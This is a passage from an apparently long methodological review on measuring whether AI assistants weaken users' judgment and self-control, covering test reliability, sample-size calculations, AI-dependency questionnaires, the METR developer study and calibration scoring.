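Tasks B and C have the best and worst reliability in the table, but without a baseline they need the same sample size. *Reliability and statistical power* (Krajcsi, 2026) explains that power depends on the sum of the true variance and the error variance, while reliability depends on their ratio. Tasks with very different reliability can therefore have the same total variance.

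Careless testing can even raise reliability. In a simulation in Luck Lab's *Why experimentalists should ignore reliability and focus on precision*, people's scores on odd and even trials correlate at 0.587 when everyone is well rested and at 0.969 when some are sleepy, although each score is equally precise. (The advantage would disappear if people came back on another day, since different people would be sleepy.)

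The last row of the table gives the sample needed if the trial also tests everybody before it starts. Analysis of covariance uses each person's baseline score to predict their final score, then compares the groups on the part of the final score that the baseline doesn't predict. This multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between baseline and final scores. If nothing except the harm changes during the year, r equals the ICC, so task A needs 500 × 0.75 = 375 people and task B needs 2,500 × 0.19 = 475.

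Task B gains so much because the baseline removes stable differences between people, which were most of its variance. Under the same assumption, the variance left after the adjustment is

remaining variance = error variance × (1 + ICC)

The ICC lies between 0 and 1, so the remaining variance is never more than twice the error variance, however much people differ. A trial with a good baseline can therefore recruit a varied group of users with little loss of precision, but a good baseline can't make up for a noisy test.

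Over a year, people change for many reasons, so r falls below the ICC. Walters and colleagues calculated 464 values of r from 20 medical trials in which patients reported on their own health. r averaged 0.50 and fell by about 0.003 for each additional month between the two measurements. With an r of 0.50, task B would need about 1,900 people per group instead of 480. Walters and colleagues warn against automatically cutting the planned sample by a quarter when a trial has a baseline measurement.

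If the trial simply subtracted each person's baseline from their final score, it would need about 500 people per group to detect the harm with either task A or task B. It would detect the harm even though these change scores would have zero reliability within each group. The reliability would be zero because everyone in a group really changed by the same amount, so their change scores differ only through noise. *Beyond classical metrics* points out that even a perfect measure can give change scores with zero or undefined reliability in this situation.

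### Milliseconds or standard deviations

In *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, Povilas Karvelis and Andreea Diaconescu appear to contradict this. They argue that poor reliability shrinks differences between groups much as it shrinks correlations, and they quote six papers that they think wrongly reassured researchers. For groups that don't depend on a noisy measurement, such as the two arms of a trial, their formula is

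observed effect = true effect × √ICC

where both effects are in standard deviations. Random error doesn't bias the raw difference between the groups, but it widens the spread of scores by which researchers divide that difference.

The formula is correct and fits the example. On task A, the true effect is 5/20, or 0.25 standard deviations, and noise reduces it to 0.18. On task B, noise reduces the effect by only about 5%, but the true effect is just 5/60, or 0.083 standard deviations, because the same 5 milliseconds is divided by a larger spread.

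If the harm were instead a quarter of the true spread on each task, it would be 5 milliseconds on task A and 15 on task B. Without any baseline, task B would then need about 280 people per group and task A would need 500, so task B, the more reliable task, would be the better choice.

De Schryver, Hughes and colleagues (2016), in *Unreliable Yet Still Replicable*, had already worked out both cases for a fixed raw difference between two groups. Power rose with reliability when they varied the error and held the true spread constant, but fell as reliability rose when they varied the true spread and held the error constant. Karvelis and Diaconescu count this paper among the six mistaken ones because it stated that low reliability is a problem only for comparing individuals. That claim is too strong, as task C shows. But the two papers' calculations don't conflict, since De Schryver and colleagues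 assume a harm of a fixed number of milliseconds and Karvelis and Diaconescu assume one of a fixed number of true standard deviations.

Which assumption suits AI depends on how the harm works, and researchers can't settle that with statistics. An assistant might reduce everyone's practice by about the same amount, or it might push people further along a dimension on which they already differ widely. Either way, trials should report results in raw units as well as standardized ones. Otherwise, two trials that both found a loss of 5 milliseconds could appear in print as effects of 0.18 and 0.08, and a reader could conclude that one product was twice as harmful as the other.

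Karvelis and Diaconescu's warning applies in full when researchers create the groups themselves by splitting a noisy scale. For example, a study might ask people how much they use AI and compare the top half with the bottom half. Errors in those answers put some heavy users in the light group and some light users in the heavy group, so an unreliable measure of use also shrinks the difference between the groups. Splitting the scale discards information as well, and Karvelis and Diaconescu ask researchers to avoid it wherever possible.

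### Who is harmed

To find out who is harmed, researchers have to relate differences in people's decline to something else about them, such as how much they use AI. Here reliability matters directly. Spearman's attenuation formula, which is the correction from the last section turned round, gives the correlation that a study should expect to observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

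Suppose the true correlation between AI use and decline is 0.30, and a study measures use with a reliability of 0.5 and decline with a reliability of 0.6. On average, the study would observe a correlation of 0.30 × √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.164. For 80% power, it would need about 290 people to detect that correlation, compared with about 85 to detect one of 0.30.

A team that recruited 85 people without accounting for reliability would have only about a one-in-three chance of a significant result. Any significant result would also be misleading, because with 85 people a correlation must reach about 0.21 to be significant, which is higher than the 0.16 the team should expect. Hedge and colleagues point out that when journals prefer significant findings, noisy measures can therefore make published correlations too large, even though noise makes correlations smaller on average.

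*A standard for test reliability in group research* notes that a larger sample can make up for the lost statistical power. But the study of 290 people would still report a correlation of about 0.16 unless it corrected for measurement noise.

A reliability of 0.6 for decline is also generous. Decline is a difference between two scores, each with its own error, so if the errors are independent

reliability of decline = variance of true decline / (variance of true decline + 2 × error variance)

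If the 5-millisecond harm now varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, the reliability of decline is 100/(100 + 800), or 0.11, on both tasks, because they have the same error. Task B's ICC of 0.90 means that it ranks people well by their level, but doesn't guarantee that it can rank them by how much they have declined. With a reliability of 0.11 for decline and 0.5 for use, a true correlation of 0.30 between use and decline would appear as 0.07, and a study would need nearly 1,600 people to detect it.

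Change scores aren't always this unreliable. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* criticizes them but acknowledges that they can be reliable when people's true changes vary a lot compared with the error. On tasks A and B, a reliability of 0.6 would require true declines to have a standard deviation of about 35 milliseconds, seven times the average harm. That could happen if AI badly affected a minority of people and had no effect on the rest.

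A dose-response analysis estimates how much more people decline for each extra hour of use. Random error in the measure of use flattens this slope, on average multiplying it by the measure's reliability. If each daily hour actually added 2 milliseconds of decline and the measure of use had a reliability of 0.5, the study would on average estimate 1 millisecond. Noise in the decline scores wouldn't bias the slope in milliseconds, but it would make the estimate less certain. Researchers can avoid the flattening by randomly assigning amounts of use and analysing the assigned amounts, although people don't always comply.

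Without random assignment, researchers also have to adjust for traits that might lead to both heavy AI use and a decline in judgment or self-control, and they measure those traits with error too. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* reports simulations in which detecting an effect of 0.2 took about 200 people when the control variable was measured without error, 400 with a little error and 2,300 with a lot.

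A moderator analysis tests whether AI harms one kind of person more than another, for instance whether impulsive people lose more self-control. A trial of task A with a baseline needs about 760 people in total to detect an average harm of 5 milliseconds. Finding out whether the impulsive half of the sample loses 5 milliseconds more than the other half takes about 3,000. Estimating the harm separately in each half doubles the variance of each estimate, because each uses half as many people, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles it again. Detecting a gap of 2.5 milliseconds would take about 12,000 people. These sample sizes are large enough only if the trial sorts people by impulsiveness without error. If it uses a test with a reliability of 0.5, the measured gap shrinks to about 71% of its true size and the required sample doubles.

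*Evaluating Effect Moderators in Cognitive Versus Behavioral Based CBT-Modules and Sequences* gives an example from a trial that aimed to prevent depression in adolescents. The planners knew the fourfold rule. They needed 64 people per arm to detect an average effect of 0.33 standard deviations, and they expected that all four arms together, 256 people, would be enough to detect moderators too. They later calculated that the trial could detect a moderator effect of 0.46 standard deviations, which is larger than the average effect they had designed it to find.

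A null result from such an analysis is weak evidence that everybody is equally safe. Noise in the test pulls the estimate toward zero, and the sample is usually too small to detect what remains. For a null result to count, *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews* requires researchers to first specify the smallest moderator effect that would matter, without looking at the observed effect, and then show that the study had high power to detect it. Better measurement helps more than the power figures alone suggest. *Nothing wrong about change* simulated studies of who benefits from cognitive training and found that larger samples mostly narrowed the uncertainty around an estimate, while more reliable tests also moved the estimate away from zero.

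Detecting that a trait predicts harm is much easier than identifying which people are harmed. Karvelis and Diaconescu cite a benchmark that a diagnostic test should correctly classify at least 80% of people with a condition and 80% of people without it. To meet it, the two groups' average observed scores must differ by 1.66 standard deviations. On a task with an ICC of 0.5, harmed users' true scores would have to differ from other users' by about 2.3 standard deviations of the true scores before the task could serve as a screening test.

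### Has this person changed?

A single user who takes a test before and after a year with an AI assistant has no group to average out the errors. If nothing about the person has changed, the difference between the two scores is just the second error minus the first. The variances of independent errors add up even when researchers subtract the scores, so the difference has a variance of twice the squared standard error of measurement, and its standard deviation is √2 times that standard error. About 95% of such differences fall within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. De Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006), in *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires*, accordingly define

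smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

In the two Cardiff studies by Hedge and colleagues, the standard error of the Stroop effect was 21 and 24 milliseconds, so one person's score has to change by about 58 to 67 milliseconds before measurement error becomes an unlikely explanation. The average Stroop effect in the 261-person data set from the last section was 59 milliseconds, so a student's score could double between sessions without being good evidence that the student had changed.

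Even that threshold is lenient. If a researcher applied it to 1,000 users whose self-control hadn't changed, about 25 would appear to have worsened. It would also miss half of the users whose scores had truly worsened by 58 milliseconds, because noise would put their measured change below the threshold. Using the smaller of the two standard errors, the test would catch 80% of harmed users only if their scores had truly worsened by about 83 milliseconds. The standard error also leaves out the improvement everyone gets from practice, which can mask a loss unless the researcher knows how much people who don't use AI improve on a second test.

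The smallest detectable change is 55 milliseconds on both task A and task B, so the tasks are equally good at detecting change in one person, though task B is far better at ranking people. The same thing happened at the group level in the trial. The ICC measures error relative to the differences between people, and those differences are irrelevant when comparing one person's scores a year apart.

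The threshold for detecting a group's average change is the threshold for one person divided by the square root of the number of people. With 100 people, a threshold of 58 milliseconds for one person becomes about 6 for the group, if everyone changes by a similar amount. *The effect of acute exercise on objectively measured sleep and cognition* used this group threshold in a study of older adults. It tested everyone three times before they exercised and estimated the error from the second and third tests, assuming that most of the practice effect would be over by then.

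The only way to lower the threshold for one person is to measure that person more. Averaging four sessions before and four sessions after would halve it to about 29 milliseconds, if the errors in different sessions are independent. Lowering it to the 5 milliseconds that a trial can detect would take about 30 hours of Stroop testing on each occasion at the Cardiff pace, even if random variation from one Stroop response to the next were the only source of error.

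De Vet and colleagues argue that a detectable change should not be confused with an important one. To decide what is important, researchers need an outside standard, such as patients' own judgment of whether they have got better or worse. In the research they review, the smallest important change was often about one standard error of measurement when studies counted a slight change as important, and about 2.5 when they required a moderate or large one. Both are below the smallest detectable change, which is 2.77 standard errors. *Score interpretation thresholds*, a study of a thyroid cancer questionnaire, recommends treating a change that is large enough to matter but too small to detect as suggestive rather than confirmed. The outside standard for deciding how many milliseconds of Stroop interference amount to harm might be whether people still go to bed when they meant to.

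### Questionnaires that hold steady

The UPPS-P impulsivity questionnaire ranked the Cardiff students much more consistently than most of the tasks did, but it isn't precise enough to judge whether one person has changed either. On its scale for acting rashly when upset, which has twelve questions answered from 1 to 4, the standard error was about 0.3 points, so the smallest detectable change is about 0.8 points. To change that much, a person would have to move about ten of the twelve answers by a full step in the same direction.

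A questionnaire can also miss real change, and the standard error doesn't reveal this. Hedge and colleagues note that a questionnaire written to capture stable traits should resist the influence of passing circumstances. People who write such questionnaires ask what respondents are like in general, and they have reason to drop questions whose answers fluctuate. If the man from the opening section has talked to his AI companion until two in the morning for three months, and a questionnaire asks whether he usually sticks to his plans, he may well answer based on the previous twenty years. His score would stay the same and the ICC would look excellent, even though he had changed.

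*How discriminating are discriminative instruments?* describes a framework from McMaster University that some health researchers use to separate evaluative instruments, which measure change over time, from discriminative ones, which measure differences between people. Norman (2008) replied in *Discrimination and reliability* that he and a co-author reject the idea that different purposes need different instruments. One instrument can do both jobs if its error is small compared with both the differences between people and the changes within them. But an ICC is evidence only about how well an instrument measures differences between people, so researchers have to test separately how well it measures change.

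Researchers can check whether a test detects change by giving it to people who have changed for a known reason. The stop-signal task had ICCs of only 0.36 and 0.49 in Cardiff, yet it responds to alcohol, which disrupted performance on stop-signal or go/no-go tasks in several experiments that Hedge and colleagues cite. A study that followed people's drinking over time also used the UPPS-P as an outcome. An unchanged score on a trait questionnaire can be taken as a sign that AI did no harm only if the score is known to move when self-control gets worse.

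## Do questionnaires work better than tasks?

Most research on AI dependence relies on questionnaires. They usually rank people more consistently than laboratory tasks do, but they can miss change. Whether they also detect harm better depends on what their scores predict and whether people know the answers to the questions.

### What the questions ask

*The measurement of self-regulation in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study* (Marek, Heep and Hildebrandt, 2025) quotes items from a children's version of the UPPS-P, the impulsivity questionnaire that the Cardiff students filled in. The items include "I almost always finish projects that I start" and "I tend to act without thinking when I am very, very happy".

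To answer the first, a person has to think back over many projects and sum them up on a four-point scale. They are averaging their own behavior, roughly and from memory, whereas a laboratory needs hundreds of trials to get an average. A bad night's sleep can slow every response in a Stroop session, but it barely changes someone's opinion about whether they finish things.

Questionnaires also look consistent because people repeat their mistakes. Boon-Falleur, Bouguen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* that people adjust their answers to look good and judge themselves by the standards of those around them. A fairly organized person in a very organized office may rate herself as scatterbrained, and she will probably do so again next month. The ICC can't distinguish these habits from real differences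 in self-control. If real self-control accounted for 60% of the variance in scores, habits of answering for 30% and random error for 10%, the ICC would be 0.90.

### What 522 people's scores predicted

The project that supplied Enkavi and colleagues' retest data also compared tasks with questionnaires. In *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* (2019), Ian Eisenberg and colleagues analysed 193 scores for each of its 522 participants, who had completed 37 tasks and 22 questionnaires. Some tasks and questionnaires were supposed to measure the same thing, such as impulsivity, but the two kinds of measure correlated only weakly, and neither could predict scores on the other.

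Eisenberg and colleagues then condensed the scores into twelve questionnaire dimensions and five task dimensions, and used each set to predict eight outcomes, including binge drinking, daily smoking, obesity, mental health and income. They fitted each prediction formula to nine tenths of the participants and tested it on the rest, so that fitting chance patterns would not inflate its measured accuracy. R² is the share of the differences between people in an outcome that a formula predicts.

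| | Questionnaires | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average retest ICC, single scores | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Average retest correlation, combined dimensions | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Average R² across the eight outcomes | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Highest R² for any outcome | 0.29 | 0.06 |

(The ICCs describe the average of two sessions. For a single session they would be nearer 0.67 and 0.29.)

Even the questionnaires explained only 10% of the differences (R² = 0.10, a correlation of about 0.32). The tasks predicted almost nothing, and noise in the combined scores can't be the reason, because a reliability of 0.82 shrinks a correlation by only about a tenth.

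However, the combined task scores may not measure much self-control. Three of the five dimensions mainly reflected how fast people processed information, how cautious they were, and how fast they perceived things and pressed keys. The fourth covered choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, and the fifth covered tasks that allow a strategy, such as tests of working memory. None specifically measured the ability to handle conflict between competing responses, which the Stroop and flanker effects are meant to isolate. That ability might still matter in daily life but be measured too poorly for its effect to show.

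### Best behaviour and usual behaviour

A common explanation for the gap is that tasks measure people at their best, while questionnaires measure what they usually do. In the laboratory, someone explains what to do, nothing more attractive is available, and participants only have to try hard for a short time. Someone who talks to an AI companion until two in the morning may be quick to cancel a key press when a tone sounds in the laboratory, but at home there is no signal to stop talking and go to bed.

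*Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* gives some support to this explanation. It compared the stop-signal reaction times of 132 students with their questionnaire scores for "urgency", the tendency to act rashly when emotions run high, and found moderate evidence that the two were unrelated. This is more informative than failing to find a link. A standard stop-signal task involves hardly any emotion, and in one earlier experiment the link was stronger when participants were under threat.

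If the explanation is right, each kind of measure can miss a different harm. An AI assistant might leave people able to concentrate but less inclined to, and a task that makes them concentrate wouldn't detect that. The assistant might also weaken an ability without changing how people see themselves, and a questionnaire would miss that.

But the questionnaires may have done well because participants in the study by Eisenberg and colleagues reported the outcomes themselves, so the same habits of answering could affect both their questionnaire scores and the outcomes they reported. The team also suggests that people may infer their character from their behaviour. Someone who knows that he drinks heavily may conclude that he is impulsive, and his questionnaire score would then "predict" drinking he had already taken into account.

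### Outcomes from school records

Boon-Falleur and colleagues could test this because they had both kinds of outcome. They studied 3,997 pupils in 97 French middle schools, who filled in questionnaires about their self-control, grit and conscientiousness. One teacher per class also rated each pupil. The pupils then did a nine-minute task in which they could solve subtraction problems or watch entertaining videos.

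Before analysing the data, the team asked 114 researchers which method would work best, and 81% expected the task to work better than the teachers' assessments. The table shows how strongly each measure was related to two outcomes, on a scale that can be read much like a correlation.

| | Homework time, by the pupils' own account | Discipline, from school records |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils' questionnaires | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.27 |
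| Teachers' ratings | 0.06 to 0.08 | 0.40 to 0.47 |
| Task | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The pupils' questionnaires best predicted what pupils said about their homework. They predicted the lateness, absences and punishments in the school's files only somewhat better than the task did, and teachers' ratings predicted these much better than either. In the American study too, the questionnaires probably did better than the tasks partly because the outcomes were also self-reported.

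Teachers know who has been in detention, which could have inflated their figures. The team therefore tested how well each measure predicted the following year's discipline and grades after adjusting for the current year's, and the teachers' ratings again did best. The pupils' questionnaires weren't clearly more consistent than the task, either. Questionnaire scores taken a year apart correlated at 0.48 to 0.53, and task scores at 0.41 to 0.51. The task measures problems solved and time spent working, so it avoids the subtraction that makes the Stroop effect unreliable.

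These were thirteen-year-olds, whose teachers watch them for hours every week. Adults have observers too, such as the editor who counts the mistakes in the analyst's briefings, and studies of AI users could draw on them more. But people who live alone and confide mainly in an AI companion may have no such observer.

### Questionnaires about AI

*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* counts at least seven instruments for measuring problematic use, each supported by only a few studies. One is the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which Yu and colleagues developed with 1,040 Taiwanese adults. Its eleven questions derive from psychiatrists' criteria for addiction, according to *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026). They cover preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance (needing more for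 the same effect), loss of control, conflict with other parts of life, and using ChatGPT to change one's mood.

The Generative AI Dependency Scale also has eleven questions. *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale* started with thirty candidate items based on research on internet and smartphone addiction, and tested them in six studies with 1,333 people in the United States and Singapore. It kept items on preoccupation, negative consequences and withdrawal, but dropped those on tolerance. That seems sensible, since people may use AI more each month simply because they find more uses for it.

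The table quotes items from this scale and three others. The two items from this scale appear in *Generative AI dependency and perceived learning outcomes among university students* and *Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning and generative AI dependency*. Tran and colleagues print all twelve items of the LLM-D12, which measures dependency on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Zhang, Leng and Xu list the items of the GAI (generative AI) Dependence Scale. *The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency* describes a 15-item scale whose developers started from the Internet Addiction Test.

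| Scale | Item | What agreement indicates |
|---|---|---|
| GAI Dependence Scale | "I use GAI more frequently" | Use |
| GAI Dependence Scale | "I often copy the content generated by GAI without any changes" | Cognitive offloading |
| Generative AI Dependency Scale | "My decisions are often influenced by generative AI" | Influence, for better or worse |
| Generative AI Dependency Scale | "I get frustrated or irritable when I am unable to use generative AI" | Withdrawal, or ordinary annoyance |
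| LLM-D12, instrumental half | "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions" | Low confidence without AI |
| LLM-D12, relationship half | "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion" | Attachment |
| 15-item scale | "People around me have commented that I can't work/think without AI" | Dependence, as others see it |

None of these items shows that anyone's judgment or self-control has got worse. The LLM-D12 also has an item about losing track of time while using the system, which comes closer to a loss of control. *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students* used nine items from another scale. One of them is about harm, but it records only people's opinion of whether their independent critical thinking has weakened. The other eight cover matters such as discomfort without AI and difficulty cutting down, and the total score doesn't show which of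 these a person reported.

Tran and colleagues make the same complaint about the addiction-based scales. Someone who uses AI intensively to save time can get a similar score to someone who uses it because they are lonely. The LLM-D12 therefore scores reliance on AI for tasks and decisions separately from reliance on it for company. Among 386 Spanish users, the two halves shared only about a third of their variance after correction for measurement error.

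Those users could take part only if they used AI almost daily or felt significantly dependent on it. Yet on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), they averaged 2.1 for feeling uneasy about making decisions without it. They averaged 1.7 for the statement that it makes them feel less alone and reduces their need to talk to others.

In some groups, nearly everyone uses AI, so asking only whether they do is no longer useful. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (Hossain and Nawmi, 2026) cites a survey in which 95% of British undergraduates used it. The paper's own questionnaire, tested on 382 American students, distinguishes ways of relying on AI, such as delegating only surface tasks or handing over the whole job. Handing over work and critically evaluating the output were separate dimensions, so students who hand over a lot do not necessarily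 check little.

The Generative AI Dependency Scale ranks people consistently, with a retest ICC of 0.87, but by the formula in the last section, one person's score would have to change by about a standard deviation to exceed measurement error. Even a real change would be hard to interpret. *Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing across a nine-week active-control study* used a different dependency questionnaire and cautions that a change in the score does not establish healthier use or an ability to write independently.

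The thirteen-item Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale measures whether people verify what AI produces, want to understand how it works, and reflect on the consequences of relying on it. Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) developed it in six studies with 1,341 people, reported in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*. The correlation between people's first and repeat scores was 0.70 after one week and 0.65 after two, so an individual's score would have to change by about 1.6 standard deviations over two weeks to be distinguishable from measurement error.

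Unlike most of the dependence scales, the scale has been tested against behaviour. People with higher scores more accurately judged whether claims in a chatbot fact-checking task were true, so the scale is useful for describing who checks. Researchers can't use it to show that using AI made anyone check less unless they follow people over time or randomly assign their AI use.

### Treating heavy use as illness

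Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, object to the idea of ChatGPT addiction. They counted at least four scales for it, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They argue that calling a behaviour an addiction requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and trouble functioning in daily life, which research on chatbots had not provided. They see the idea as one of many panics about new technologies and warn that it could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation.

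The wording of questionnaire items can make ordinary frustration look like withdrawal. Most office workers would be frustrated and irritable if their email stopped working, but nobody would diagnose them with withdrawal. Definitions can also assume the harm. *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses* describes dependence as a surrender of mental work that degrades people's capabilities. Under that definition, calling a student dependent implies that the student's abilities have declined, even if the study measured only attitudes.

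Researchers who study chatbot addiction reply that real problems do damage even when nobody diagnoses them, and that few studies have yet asked people who feel addicted what happened to them. Without such studies, evidence of impairment is unlikely to turn up. Tran and colleagues take a middle position. They use the word "dependency" but hold that it need not involve dysfunction, although it may become a problem in some circumstances.

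The objection is strong against the scales, since a high score doesn't establish an illness. It is weaker against the possibility of harm, because the lack of good evidence in 2025 doesn't establish that heavy users are fine. Adding more questions about preoccupation won't settle whether heavy use is harmful. Researchers would have to show that high scorers lose sleep, miss work or neglect people they care about, preferably from records or other people's accounts, and that the heavy use came first. At least one study has followed problematic use for a year.

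### A correlation between two questionnaires

Newspapers and researchers often cite Michael Gerlich's 2025 survey of 666 people as evidence that AI weakens thinking. Alam (2026) writes in *PAUSE* that respondents who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, that cognitive offloading statistically explained the link, and that the link was strongest among younger users.

In Gerlich's survey, people who reported using AI more also tended to report thinking less critically. But Gerlich surveyed everyone at only one point in time, so the survey does not show whether anyone's thinking declined.

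The role of offloading also doesn't show what causes what. Suppose that AI use correlates with offloading at 0.6, and offloading correlates with critical thinking at −0.6. If AI use makes people offload, and offloading weakens their thinking, then AI use and critical thinking should correlate at 0.6 × −0.6 = −0.36. The expected correlation is the same if people who think less critically offload more and therefore use AI more, or if a preference for offloading leads people both to use AI and to think less critically. A mediation analysis couldn't distinguish between these three explanations.

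The way people answer questionnaires can also create a correlation. Some people like to present themselves as independent thinkers, so they report thinking critically and play down their use of AI. If this tendency accounted for a fifth of the variance in each score, it would produce a correlation of −0.20 even if actual AI use and critical thinking were unrelated.

Whether the correlation is positive or negative also depends on the questions asked. Lau and colleagues found that people who used AI more often scored higher on critical thinking in AI use. Both this result and Gerlich's can be right, since frequent users might check AI output more but reason less on their own, or keen users might be more interested in how AI works. Neither correlation proves that AI use harms or improves critical thinking.

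### Can people notice their own decline?

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by asking people directly whether their thinking has got worse since they started using AI. But respondents would have to judge their present ability, remember their former ability, and compare the two.

People have difficulty rating even their own knowledge accurately. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies that compared people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI with their test scores. The average correlation was 0.055 (95% interval −0.047 to 0.156), so the ratings were almost no help in identifying who knew more. All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, and knowing about AI is not the same as judging well. Still, people who can't accurately rate their knowledge of a subject with right and wrong answers are unlikely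 to do better with something as vague as critical thinking.

Noticing a decline should be harder still, because AI removes the usual warning signs. The analyst's briefings stayed good all year while she used the assistant. She had no reason to suspect a problem until the assistant went down and she wrote a bad briefing without it, and even that could have been bad luck.

An experiment by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, shows how badly people can misjudge AI's effect on their own work. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced software developers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Afterwards they estimated that it had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer on the tasks where they could use it.

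That result is now out of date as a measure of how AI affects programmers' speed. In February 2026 METR reported on a follow-up in which developers from the first study were an estimated 18% faster with AI, although the interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The follow-up doesn't change the earlier finding that developers misjudged the direction of a sizeable effect on work they had only just finished. But they were judging their speed with a tool, not a loss of ability, so that experiment is only indirect evidence about whether people would notice a decline in their abilities.

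People are better able to answer narrower questions. Alam's self-check asks how often someone did particular things in the last two weeks, not what kind of person they are. Alam presents it as an aid to reflection, with no evidence yet that it is reliable or valid, but people can answer such questions with less reliance on memory and without comparing themselves to how they used to be. Some facts about self-control can also come only from the user. An app can record that a man stopped talking to his companion at 2 a.m., but only he can report whether he had meant to stop at 11 p.m.

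## How can judgment be scored?

People are bad at telling whether their own judgment has declined, so researchers have to compare it with some standard other than self-assessment. Suppose a man asks an AI assistant whether he should take a job in another city. Researchers could score his judgment by four standards.

| Standard | Good judgment means | In his case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Beliefs match known answers | He is right about what rent costs there |
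| Calibration | Confidence matches how often a person is right | Of the things he feels 80% sure about, about 80% are true |
| Consistency | Equivalent descriptions lead to the same choice | "A 90% chance of keeping the job" and "a 10% chance of losing it" have the same effect on him |
| Fit with values | The person still endorses the choice, and the reasons for it, on later reflection | A year on, he thinks he gave the right weight to living near his parents |

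An assistant could improve his judgment by one standard and worsen it by another. It might correct his rent figures but also lead him to care less about his parents than he would on reflection.

### Accuracy and confidence

A quiz gives the same mark to someone who knows the answer and someone who guesses it. To score confidence as well, researchers can ask people how likely they think it is that each answer is right. The Brier score is the average squared gap between that probability and the outcome:

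Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a person gives each answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and someone who puts 50% on every answer scores 0.25. Confident mistakes raise the score most. A wrong answer contributes a squared difference of 0.81 if the person was 90% sure of it and 0.36 if the person was 60% sure. People get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

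Suppose a woman answers 100 true-or-false questions without AI, uses an assistant for a year, and then answers 100 similar questions, again without AI. She gets 70 right both times, but she is 70% sure of each answer the first time and 90% sure the second time.

Before: 0.70 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.30 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

After: 0.70 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.30 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

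She knows as much as before, but her score is now no better than if she had called every answer a coin toss. When someone is equally confident throughout, the score splits into two parts:

Brier score = accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + (confidence − accuracy)²

The first part stays at 0.21, and her overconfidence adds 0.04. A test of accuracy alone would miss this change, but a Brier score can improve even as overconfidence grows. If she had got 80 right and been completely certain of every answer, she would have scored 0.20, slightly better than at the start, although a fifth of her answers were wrong. Studies therefore need to report accuracy and confidence separately, alongside the Brier score.

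### Consistency

Many choices have no correct answer, but researchers can still check whether a person's choices are consistent. The Adult Decision-Making Competence battery (A-DMC) does this with several kinds of question. UBC Sauder's *Adult - Decision Making Competence* gives examples. In one, a pesticide threatens 1,200 endangered animals, and people choose between saving 600 for sure and a gamble with a 75% chance of saving 800 and a 25% chance of saving none. The battery also includes equivalent choices that describe losses instead of gains, and people lose points if their answers differ. Another pair of questions asks for the chance of having a car accident next year and the chance of driving without one. The two answers should add up to 100%.

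Economists use a stricter test. Someone who chooses A over B and B over C should also choose A over C. *The Impact of Menstrual Cycle Phase on Economic Choice and Rationality* explains that people who keep breaking this rule can't be pursuing any single stable goal.

Passing a consistency test is weaker evidence of good judgment than failing one is of poor judgment. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* found that worms choose food as if they were maximizing economic utility, and it cautions that consistent choices don't establish that anyone reasoned about them. A person who accepted every recommendation from a consistent assistant would also pass, even if the recommendations served someone else's goals. *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases* raises another problem, which is that people can more easily tell what is being tested when they answer both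 versions of a question. Giving AI users the same pairs of questions every few months would make this worse.

### Do the scores hold steady?

*The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) reviewed 108 studies of individual differences in 41 biases. Of the 78 studies that used several questions per bias, only 14 reported how reliable the scores were. Most published values for internal consistency (how well a person's answers to different questions agree within one sitting) were above the usual standard of 0.70.

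Only two of the studies tested people twice. On the A-DMC, the correlation between the two occasions was 0.58 for framing, 0.61 for ignoring money already spent (sunk costs) and 0.47 for matching confidence to knowledge. With a reliability of 0.47, one person's confidence score would have to change by about two standard deviations to stand out from measurement error. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021) describes tests that took a shortcut by adding up single questions about many different biases, and these also had low reliability. One with 15 questions had an internal consistency of 0.48, and two 13-question versions of another had 0.37 and 0.23.

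The longest follow-up, *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018), covers 146 people who took a youth version of the battery at 19 and the adult version at 30.

| Task | Internal consistency at 30 | Correlation between 19 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Applying decision rules | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Recognizing social norms | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Resisting sunk costs | 0.55 | 0.18 |
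| Resisting framing | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Consistent risk estimates | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Matching confidence to knowledge | 0.80 | −0.03 |
| Overall score | 0.81 | 0.50 |

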